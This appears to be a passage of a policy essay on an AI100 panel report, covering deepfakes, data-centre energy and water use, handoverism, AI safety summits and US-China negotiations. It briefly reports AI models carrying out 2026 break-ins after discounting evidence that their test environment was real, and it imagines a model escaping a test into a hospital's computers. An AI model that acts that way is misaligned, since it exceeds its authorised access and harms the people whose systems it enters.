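Easily made fakes also help people who want to deny something true. A politician filmed taking a bribe can say that AI made the video. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" several years before ChatGPT came out. Cameras can partly address the problem by attaching a digital signature to each picture, which lets anyone check that nobody has changed it since. That helps photographers who want people to believe them, but most existing pictures have no signature, so a missing one doesn't show that a picture is fake.

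The stakes are highest in a military crisis, when leaders have little time to check what they see. A US special operations leader warned in August that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). That forecast can't be tested yet, but the panel's narrower claim that a recording alone no longer proves much is hard to dispute.

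### Risks from science fiction

The panel also says that risks people once saw as "pure science fiction" are now emerging. The panel doesn't name them in the takeaway, but it most likely means loss of control over very capable systems. That risk was on Horvitz's list when he founded AI100, and the break-ins of 2026 are the best evidence that a mild form of it has arrived.

Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Their behavior seems closer to carelessness than rebellion, though that would be little comfort to the people affected.

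Another candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and was speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that recursive self-improvement may need limits. Writing code is only part of AI research, so the figure doesn't mean that AI does 90% of the work.

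According to the same takeaway, older ethical concerns need more attention. Stanford HAI's AI Index counted a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025. The count would rise as more people used AI, even if the technology were getting safer, and it also depends on how closely journalists look for incidents.

### Electricity, water and the vote on data centres

The panel says investment in AI is straining supplies of energy and fresh water. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, a little under 2% of the world's total. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that their use would double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of that increase.

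Even 1,000 terawatt-hours would be only about 3% of the world's electricity. The strain is mostly local, because companies build data centres close together. The agency says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

A rough calculation shows why. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, about as much as 830,000 American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which many sites remove by evaporating water. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site cooled entirely this way would evaporate about 36 million litres a day, roughly what 31,000 American households use.

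By this measure, the site's demand for electricity is more than 25 times its demand for water. The calculation leaves out the water that power stations use, but it suggests that energy is the bigger problem in most places. In a dry county with 20,000 households, the water could matter more. Operators can save water by cooling with sealed pipes and fans, though this usually takes more electricity.

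In the first week of November, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Constantin reports. These places are not a fair sample of the country, because people usually organise a vote on a data centre where many of them already object to it. Voters can also like AI and still not want a data centre near their homes.

### How much say has the public had?

The panel found that the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI. The ballot measures are an exception, but only on where data centers go. Nobody outside the companies voted on which models to train there, whose writing to use as training data, or how soon to release the models.

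The panel proposes treating deployment as a collective choice and keeping society "in the loop", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026). As stated, this principle leaves open who should decide. A parliament, a regulator and a randomly chosen citizens' assembly would each keep society in the loop, but they might well reach different decisions. In *Expert Comment*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue more bluntly for public control, saying that the public funds and fuels AI and should demand more from the companies than promises of economic growth. If the panel is right about the economy, that growth has not yet arrived.

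The Financial Times took up the panel's argument on 18 November in its article on the dangers of "handoverism", a word that had spread quickly that month. Handoverism is the view that humanity should, or inevitably will, hand control of its future to AI. Parekh credits the clearest definition to the essayist Scott Alexander, who distinguishes it from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers even at humans' expense. Handoverists still put human interests first, but think AI systems with the right goals might serve those interests better than people can.

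In Alexander's most extreme version, once people were convinced that a godlike AI was on their side, they would let it arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks how anyone could be sure of that and how most people would give their consent. A developer at a large AI company told her that he didn't want such an outcome but saw no alternative "once we achieve superintelligence, which we cannot stop at this point". The panel rejects this sense of inevitability.

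Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is larger among people in core roles at the companies. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks and based the estimate on conversations, so the numbers are little more than an impression.

A week after the Financial Times article, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that AI leaders were clashing over the idea. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against it, according to The Straits Times. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports Amodei's view in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that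 no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements are evidence against his disavowal. Even if all these executives are sincere, the episode supports the panel, because a few people who run competing companies were publicly debating whether humanity should stay in charge, and most of humanity had no part in the decision.

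### Is buying AI a way of choosing it?

A critic could reply that the public has had plenty of say. More than half of people have tried generative AI, most by choice, and many value it highly. Customers also discipline the companies quickly. Anthropic's growth slowed within months when its models compared poorly with its rivals' in the summer of 2026. Few regulators work that fast, and a committee deciding for everyone in 2022 might have kept useful tools from people who wanted them.

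This is a good argument about products, but products also affect people who didn't buy them. The victim of a faked video may never have used AI. A job applicant can refuse an interview run by AI only by giving up the chance of the job. Rahwan told hpd that his research shows AI already influencing how people speak, and people who avoid chatbots still talk to people who use them.

People can also buy something they would prefer nobody to have. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and an AI service that polishes applications costs $20. If nobody buys it, each applicant has a 10% chance. The first buyer might raise her chance to 20%, so buying makes sense for her, and then for the others as they fall behind. Once all 100 have bought it, each is back to a 10% chance and is $20 poorer. The sales figures would include all 100 applicants even if every one of them would have voted to ban the service,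 as they might.

Voting also has failings. Residents who block a data centre keep their quiet, but people elsewhere lose whatever its computers would have done for them. Elected governments could also have regulated AI much earlier, and voters rarely punished them for waiting. The panel's complaint is therefore strongest for decisions about which systems to build, because customers cannot refuse the risks of a model someone else is training, and weakest for ordinary uses of chatbots, which people can choose to avoid.

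## Have international negotiations on AI safety made no progress?

International negotiations have made some progress. Since 2023, governments have agreed on a broad description of the risks, set up public institutes that test AI models, and obtained safety promises from most leading developers. But no international agreement on frontier models legally binds the United States or China, where companies build nearly all of these models. The talks have also turned towards economic growth.

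### Where the phrase came from

The panel's own takeaway is milder. According to Smith's list, the panel calls AI governance "fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security" and finds little consensus among states on its direction. States can make some progress without agreeing on that direction.

The stronger wording reached readers through two newspapers. Japan's Yomiuri covered the report, and Kommersant summarised Yomiuri's article in Russian on 11 November, the day after publication. Kommersant puts "brought no progress" in quotation marks, but the panel's English had been translated into Japanese and then Russian, so the original may be less blunt.

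According to Kommersant, the panel also says that summits, treaties and declarations appear piecemeal, and that the declarations have no legal force and don't change what anyone considers acceptable. The panel says the United States and China treat AI as a contest they must win, and it doubts that leading countries would keep to any rules.

The AI safety summits were only three years old when the report came out, and little more than two when the panel did most of its drafting, despite the "five-year cycle" in Kommersant's headline. Talks on AI ethics began earlier, and the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021, before most people had heard of large language models.

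Stanford HAI introduces the report as describing a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance". This doesn't imply that there has been no progress, because governments can make progress and still fall further behind the technology.

### Four summits in 27 months

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to work together on identifying the risks. They also backed an international scientific report on AI risks, but did not promise to restrict any model. Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to test models.

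The most concrete result of the Seoul summit in May 2024 came from companies. Sixteen developers, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to:

1. decide what level of severe risk from its models would be intolerable;
2. explain how it would test for that risk and keep it below that level;
3. publish this framework before the next summit;
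4. not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

Government ministers signed a separate statement in Seoul. China took part in the summit but did not sign it.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain objected that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. The American objection was nearly the opposite, as Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation.

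India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, again endorsed the same declaration, though this one was less demanding. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reads the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global institutions.

### A treaty, two scientific reports and a network of testers

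In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. A country that ratifies it must assess the risks AI poses to human rights, give people a way to challenge serious violations, and report to the other ratifying countries on what it has done. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council members.

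The UN has a larger membership and weaker powers. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. A new 40-member UN scientific panel presented its first report there. The General Assembly had approved the panel's appointment in February by 117 votes to 2. The United States cast one of the two votes against, and it sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue.

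The UN's report is separate from the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the older report and co-chairs the UN panel. Carrier Management (2025) reported that 30 countries, including the United States and China, backed the first full edition in January 2025. A year later, China backed the second edition but the United States declined to, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026).

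The national testing institutes formed a network in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission, but not China. Japan AISI's *活動(International)*, a log of the Japanese institute's international activities, lists a mission statement from that month and evaluation reports on the second and third joint tests in July 2025. In a joint test, several institutes examine the same models and compare methods, for example to check whether a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swahili.

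The table answers the same four questions about each of these efforts.

| | Legally binding? | Did the US and China join? | Can outsiders check compliance? | What conduct changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | No | Both | No, its promises are too general | Britain and the US set up testing institutes |
| Seoul company commitments | No | Companies from both | Partly: they can see whether a framework exists, but rarely whether the company follows it | More developers published safety frameworks |
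| Paris statement | No | China only | No | No clear change |
| New Delhi declaration | No | Both | No | No clear change |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for countries that ratify it | The US signed but has not ratified; China has not signed | Partly, through reports and national oversight bodies | Little so far |
| UN panel and Dialogue | No | China backed both; the US opposed the panel but attended the Dialogue | There is nothing to comply with | Governments have a new forum and a regular report |
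| International AI Safety Report | No | Both in 2025, only China in 2026 | There is nothing to comply with | Governments have a common account of the risks |
| Network of institutes | No | The US only | Members publish joint test results | Institutes test models together |

### Do the texts have any force?

The criticism is correct that no summit text is legally binding. The convention is the strongest counterexample, because countries that ratify it take on obligations under international law. The panel may not have meant the convention, since Kommersant describes it as criticising declarations and the closing documents of meetings. Still, it would be wrong to take "no progress" to mean that governments had produced nothing binding.

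However, the convention does little about the dangers discussed at Bletchley. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly exempts research and development. Each country can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or take other measures. A patient in a ratifying country should have a way to contest a public hospital's decision about treatment if the hospital used AI to make it. But if a company trained a model that could break into other people's computers, the convention would leave nearly all of the response to that company's government.

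The location of the computers also limits the convention's reach. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If every country except these two ratified the convention, it would cover only about a tenth of that computing power. It could still affect American and Chinese companies when they sell to customers in ratifying countries, but not when they train their models at home.

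The claim about normative effect is easier to refute, and the Seoul commitments are the best counterexample. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the weeks before the Paris summit, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul, and that timing is hard to explain without their voluntary promise. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not evidence of this effect, because the first two companies had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the Seoul summit. In 2025 the European Commission then made a similar framework part of its code of practice for developers, and following the code is now one of the ordinary ways for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

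The effect is still modest, because each company sets its own limit. One developer might call a model intolerable only if it can attack a power grid without help, while another might call it intolerable if it doubles a skilled hacker's speed. If a new model doubles the hacker's speed but cannot attack a grid alone, the first developer could release it without breaking its commitment, but the second could not. Several signatories also missed the Paris deadline, and no government could penalise them.

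Norms can also fade. At their 2023 summit in Japan, the G7 group of rich democracies started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers and later a system for companies to report how they follow it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2025) counted 59 countries and regions in the process's group of supporters. The G7 updated the reporting system in May 2026. A month later, the leaders met in France and were joined at lunch by the heads of several AI companies, but their final texts did not mention the process, according to Tanner and colleagues.

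### From safety to economic benefit

The summits' names reflect the shift the panel describes. The first was the AI Safety Summit. The second was the AI Seoul Summit, where leaders set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. Paris then held an AI Action Summit and New Delhi an AI Impact Summit. Vance told the Paris audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. A Lawfare podcast discussed whether Paris marked a pivot in how governments everywhere would approach AI. Brookings concluded that by New Delhi the summits' organising idea had become the spread and use of AI and its contribution to development.

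The testing institutes changed their names too. Days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in December the international network also dropped "safety" from its name.

The name changes are weak evidence by themselves, and some of the work has grown since then. Tanner and colleagues report that the American centre agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

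Policy decisions are stronger evidence. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The EU, which has the most demanding AI law of any large economy, postponed its rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. Stanford HAI says American federal policy is moving towards deregulation, while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

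The shift is partly due to which countries now take part. A country with no frontier developers and few data centres has little control over how safe the models are, but a great deal to gain or lose from whether its people can use them. Such countries became the majority as the meetings grew from 28 countries to 193. In the more than 1,500 written submissions collected before the UN Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first, so the shift does not show that the world in general lost interest in safety.

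The larger number of forums also explains much of the fragmentation. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes global AI governance as fragmented and expanding quickly. In the summer of 2026, nine more countries and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. That same summer, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to host in Shanghai. Each project may be useful to its members, but a developer that dislikes one set of standards can cite another, and small foreign ministries cannot send experts to all of the forums.

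### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, eleven days after the AI100 report came out, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Science Diplomat reported the decision in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments had been discussing such weapons for 13 years.

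Experts now have two years to write a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block or weaken the result. One encouraging precedent is the convention's 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, which members agreed to before such lasers had become common weapons.

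Armies will act before negotiators agree on a text. Tanner and colleagues report that in June, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. How the international rules define these weapons will matter as much as the rules' legal status. Maven, the targeting system the US military used against Iran, ranks targets for officers to approve. Rules that covered only weapons acting without a human decision might not apply to it, even if each officer had only a few minutes to check a target.

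The decision is progress in that governments moved from discussing a problem to writing rules for it. It does not weaken the panel's criticism of the safety summits, because it concerns weapons and came out of a much older process. It also cannot bind anyone before 2028.

### Does shared science count as progress?

People who think agreeing on the facts counts as progress can point to the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed on little more than sharing research about the damage to it. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed on binding cuts to the chemicals responsible. Governments that disagree about the facts are unlikely to accept costly limits, so they may have to agree on the facts first.

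The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recorded a dispute among researchers over whether scaling and refining existing methods would be enough for rapid progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described notable advances in scientific reasoning and in agents that carry out longer tasks with less supervision. The UN panel's report reached similar conclusions. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the two reports converging on a common set of risks, including biological threats, cyberattacks and disruption to jobs. Both reports also identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a model.

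*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Swiss security policy centre GCSP, goes further and argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic risks in particular.

More practically, joint testing could help governments enforce an agreement. Suppose they agreed that nobody should release a model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The rule would be unenforceable if a British institute found that a model could give such help and a Japanese one found that it could not. Institutes that had already compared their methods could settle the disagreement faster, and companies would have less reason to dismiss an unwelcome result.

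Climate change is the sceptics' best example. Governments set up an international scientific panel on it in 1988, and its reports have been thorough and widely accepted, but annual carbon dioxide emissions are far higher now than they were then. AI resembles the ozone case in that only a few companies make the product. But ozone-depleting chemicals had affordable substitutes. AI is closer to fossil fuels in that respect, because governments that expect it to bring wealth and military power don't think it has a substitute.

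The pace of AI is another problem. The UN panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, which means it would grow about three to eight times between yearly reports. The panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Its co-chairs also declined to recommend policies, so as not to politicise the science. That probably protects the report's credibility, but it leaves the hardest step, deciding what to do, to the Dialogue, which has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

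Agreement on the science can also weaken, as it did when the United States withheld its support from the 2026 safety report. Not endorsing a report makes it easier for a government to say that it never accepted the premise, though it doesn't make the findings less sound. American officials can still read them, and many of the researchers work in American universities.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. This could be right, and it would make the scientific work more valuable, because governments in a crisis tend to use whatever plans and institutions already exist. Without tested methods, they might ban something harmless or miss the dangerous system.

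The reports and joint tests are therefore real progress towards an agreement, though they have not yet made frontier models much safer by themselves. A stronger sign of progress would be a government delaying or blocking a model because of a test whose methods other governments had already accepted. Both Washington and Beijing would have to take part for this to work globally, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) notes. They discussed AI at a summit only in September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*.

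## Can the United States and China agree on AI safety?

The United States and China can probably agree on narrow measures, such as warning each other about serious AI incidents, and in September 2026 they promised to set up a channel for such warnings. An agreement to limit how capable their models may become looks unlikely for now, because each government fears falling behind the other and neither could easily check that the other was keeping its word.

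### The panel's argument

The panel says that a few American and Chinese organisations develop the frontier models, and that both governments treat AI as a contest they must win. According to Kommersant's summary, the panel concludes that rules can work only if the two countries cooperate.

The claim about who develops frontier models is well supported. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464. Three years earlier, American models had led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks.

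MeriTalk (2026) gives the Arena gap as 2.7%, but the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Arena mostly tests everyday requests, so its scores could understate the American lead on harder tasks, such as finding security flaws. It also leaves out models that companies haven't released.

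Open-weight models complicate the claim because they make access to AI much less concentrated than its development. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, or parameters, so anyone with enough computers can run them. ABC News reports that these models have caught on even among American companies. A country with no frontier developer can get a strong model for free, but it has no say in what the next one will be able to do. Few companies outside the two countries have the money and chips to train a model near the frontier, though France's Mistral is one.

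The claim that both governments see a contest they must win fits the United States better than China. President Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". China's 2017 national plan also aimed for world leadership by 2030, but its companies now focus on getting cheap models widely adopted. In testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) said the United States would have "the decisive advantage" if only computing power and a race to human-level AI mattered. JPMorganChase calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race" but also describes a broader contest between two economic systems. It is hard to say what winning that broader contest would mean or when it would end.

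The panel's conclusion is too strong for some kinds of rules. American models carried out the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and Google reported in 2026, and American law alone could have required safer tests. But the conclusion is right about limits on how capable models can become. If the United States adopted such a limit, Chinese companies could pass it and might then publish their models' weights.

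### How the hope of winning blocks an agreement

A simple game with invented numbers shows why two governments might reject an agreement that would make both safer. Each country can slow down its most advanced AI or race ahead. It scores 10 if it wins the race, 0 if it loses, and 6 if both slow down. If only one country races, it wins.

The table gives the score a country expects under four sets of beliefs. In the third row, inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a country that secretly races, and if they do, the other country starts racing too. In the fourth, any race has a 30% chance of ending with humans losing control of AI, which scores –10 for both countries.

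| What the country believes | Both slow down | It races alone | Both race | The other races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a 70% chance of winning a race | 6 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| It has a 50% chance | 6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 50%, with inspectors | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 50%, with a risk of losing control | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | –3 |

Both countries can believe they have a 70% chance of winning, even though they cannot both be right. Each then expects a race to be worth 7 and an agreement to be worth 6, so neither wants the agreement. Inspectors would not help, because they make cheating harder without making the agreement more attractive.

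If their hopes are more modest, both countries prefer an agreement to a race, but each would do better still by cheating. In this example, inspectors solve that problem if they catch more than 80% of cheating. At exactly 80%, a country that cheats expects a payoff of 6, the same as an honest one.

Fear of losing control of AI makes cheating unattractive even without inspectors. It also deters an overconfident government, because once that fear is counted, a country that expects to win 70% of races scores only 1.9 if both race. But both governments have to share the fear, because if only one does, the other still gains by racing alone, and the worried country then does better to race as well.

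The game treats each country as a single player with fixed beliefs, but real governments disagree internally and can revise an agreement as they learn. It also leaves out how hard inspection would be. By the estimate given earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Chan says that American data centres are starting to use hundreds of thousands of chips. Satellite images could reveal such a building, but not whether a small part of it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, 5,300 chips could do the same job a year later. Inspectors would need access to the chips themselves or to the companies' records, and neither government has offered that.

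### Talks from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

Biden and President Xi Jinping achieved something more definite in Peru that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding, and it does not cover AI in early-warning systems, which could mislead the humans who decide. It was also an easy promise, because both countries already feared that a machine might start a nuclear war, and neither would gain from letting one do so.

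During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would discuss "guardrails" for AI, and called the Chinese "substantially behind us", according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. Four days after the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. On the US side, only informal remarks by Trump and Bessent confirmed the plan at first, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

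The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue, hold another round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also adopted Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

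Accounts of the summit differ on how firm the result was. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed only to discuss a channel for notifying each other about incidents, and quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to establish the channel. The firmer version is more likely to be right because both governments announced it.

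Bessent leads the American side. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported his appointment in July. China's commerce ministry has described the dialogue as part of the trade talks. This helps because senior officials already meet often and can make decisions. But either government could trade safety measures for lower tariffs, or cancel the dialogue over a dispute about soybeans. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the September meeting extended the trade truce by only two months.

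By China's account, then, the dialogue had met at least once by December 2026. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House had promised a meeting of what it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue by November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said the countries had launched a new dialogue. Six days later, the November round was still to come, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether that round took place before the end of the month.

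Bessent wants an incident channel that would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but EconoTimes notes that neither government has said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and entered a Chinese hospital's computers. The developer would have to notice and tell Washington. Officials would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, knowing that a warning would reveal what the model could do. If they sent one, Beijing would have to believe that the intrusion was an accident.

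A channel is also useless if the other country doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. AI incidents could be easier to discuss because the country responsible would be helping the other by warning it, whereas the balloon call came from the country that had fired the missile.

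### The companies' plan to slow down

In mid-September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development on safety grounds. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Amodei argued that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". He also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales.

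The plan depends on China. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and cut their speed by half. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they catch up in 16 months. If the American companies stop completely, the Chinese companies catch up in eight. If chip restrictions hold the Chinese companies to three quarters of their normal speed while the American companies go at half speed, the lead lasts 32 months. Restrictions can therefore make a slowdown last longer, but eventually the American companies have to speed up again, accept second place or reach an agreement with China. If their real lead is only three months, each of these periods shrinks by more than half.

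Beijing saw this as a plan to keep China behind. The foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reported. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic and OpenAI both say the United States must protect its lead, and a slowdown in which everyone keeps their current position favors whoever is ahead. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) recommends taking Anthropic's warning seriously without using it to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

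The plan had little support from the White House either. Trump says regulation would help China overtake the United States, and at the summit he said he intended to leave the rules for advanced AI unchanged. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, which is closer to the companies' language but commits China to nothing specific.

### Chips

American restrictions on chip exports are the main point of conflict. They are meant to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, out of China. Washington introduced broad limits in October 2022 and has tightened and loosened them several times since. China accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly, while the United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models, for example by training new models on their answers.

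The restrictions make an agreement more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States. In the game above, suppose they lower China's chance of winning from 50% to 30%. China then expects 3 from a race, so an agreement worth 6 looks better than before. But the American chance rises to 70%, which is high enough that the United States prefers to race. The American government therefore has less reason to negotiate if it believes its restrictions are working, and if it believes they are failing, it has less to offer.

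US restrictions on chip exports could make an agreement harder to check. A handful of companies supply nearly all the most advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle count them as they leave the factory. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If that happens, more of China's computing power will come from domestic chips, and only China will know how many there are. But lifting the restrictions now would give up the clearest concession Washington could offer in return for inspections.

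Trade officials have postponed the question of AI safety. The two-month extension of the truce leaves technology restrictions for the next round of negotiations, and the AI dialogue is part of the same talks. That could make a bargain easier, because the two countries could trade concessions on chips for safety checks. But an unresolved dispute over chips could also keep officials from ever discussing safety.

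### China's world AI organisation

China's answer to who should write the rules is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at the Shanghai conference a year later. The same number of countries joined China in signing the agreement to set up the organisation. Cheap models and training for their engineers probably attract these governments more than safety rules do.

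The organisation cannot limit frontier AI without the United States, which hosts about three quarters of the leading AI supercomputers' capacity. It could still give China an audience for its standards and more customers for its models. American companies would lose some of those customers, which might give Washington a reason to negotiate. Some Chinese commentators say Washington sought September's talks because the Shanghai partnerships alarmed it. The dates don't fit that account well, because Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, two months before the conference.

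### Is there an opening?

Optimists point to dangers that threaten both countries whoever is ahead. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that American models have found security flaws that experts missed for decades, that Chinese models will probably soon be able to do the same, and that a model from either country could do catastrophic harm anywhere. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told AP before the September summit that the leaders did not need a formal agreement, because simply acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries would give officials room to work. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, sees a growing need for cooperation, and Fudan University (2026) considers the long-term prospects for it promising.

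Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) argues that Bessent's plan from the May meeting, a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals, got too little attention. Neither government wants such groups to have a tool for attacking banks. But the two countries' interests conflict even here, because anyone can download an open-weight model, and Chinese companies win users by publishing weights. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models to compete with China's. A serious protocol would require both countries to withhold the weights of their most dangerous models, and either country would lose users to the other if it did so alone.

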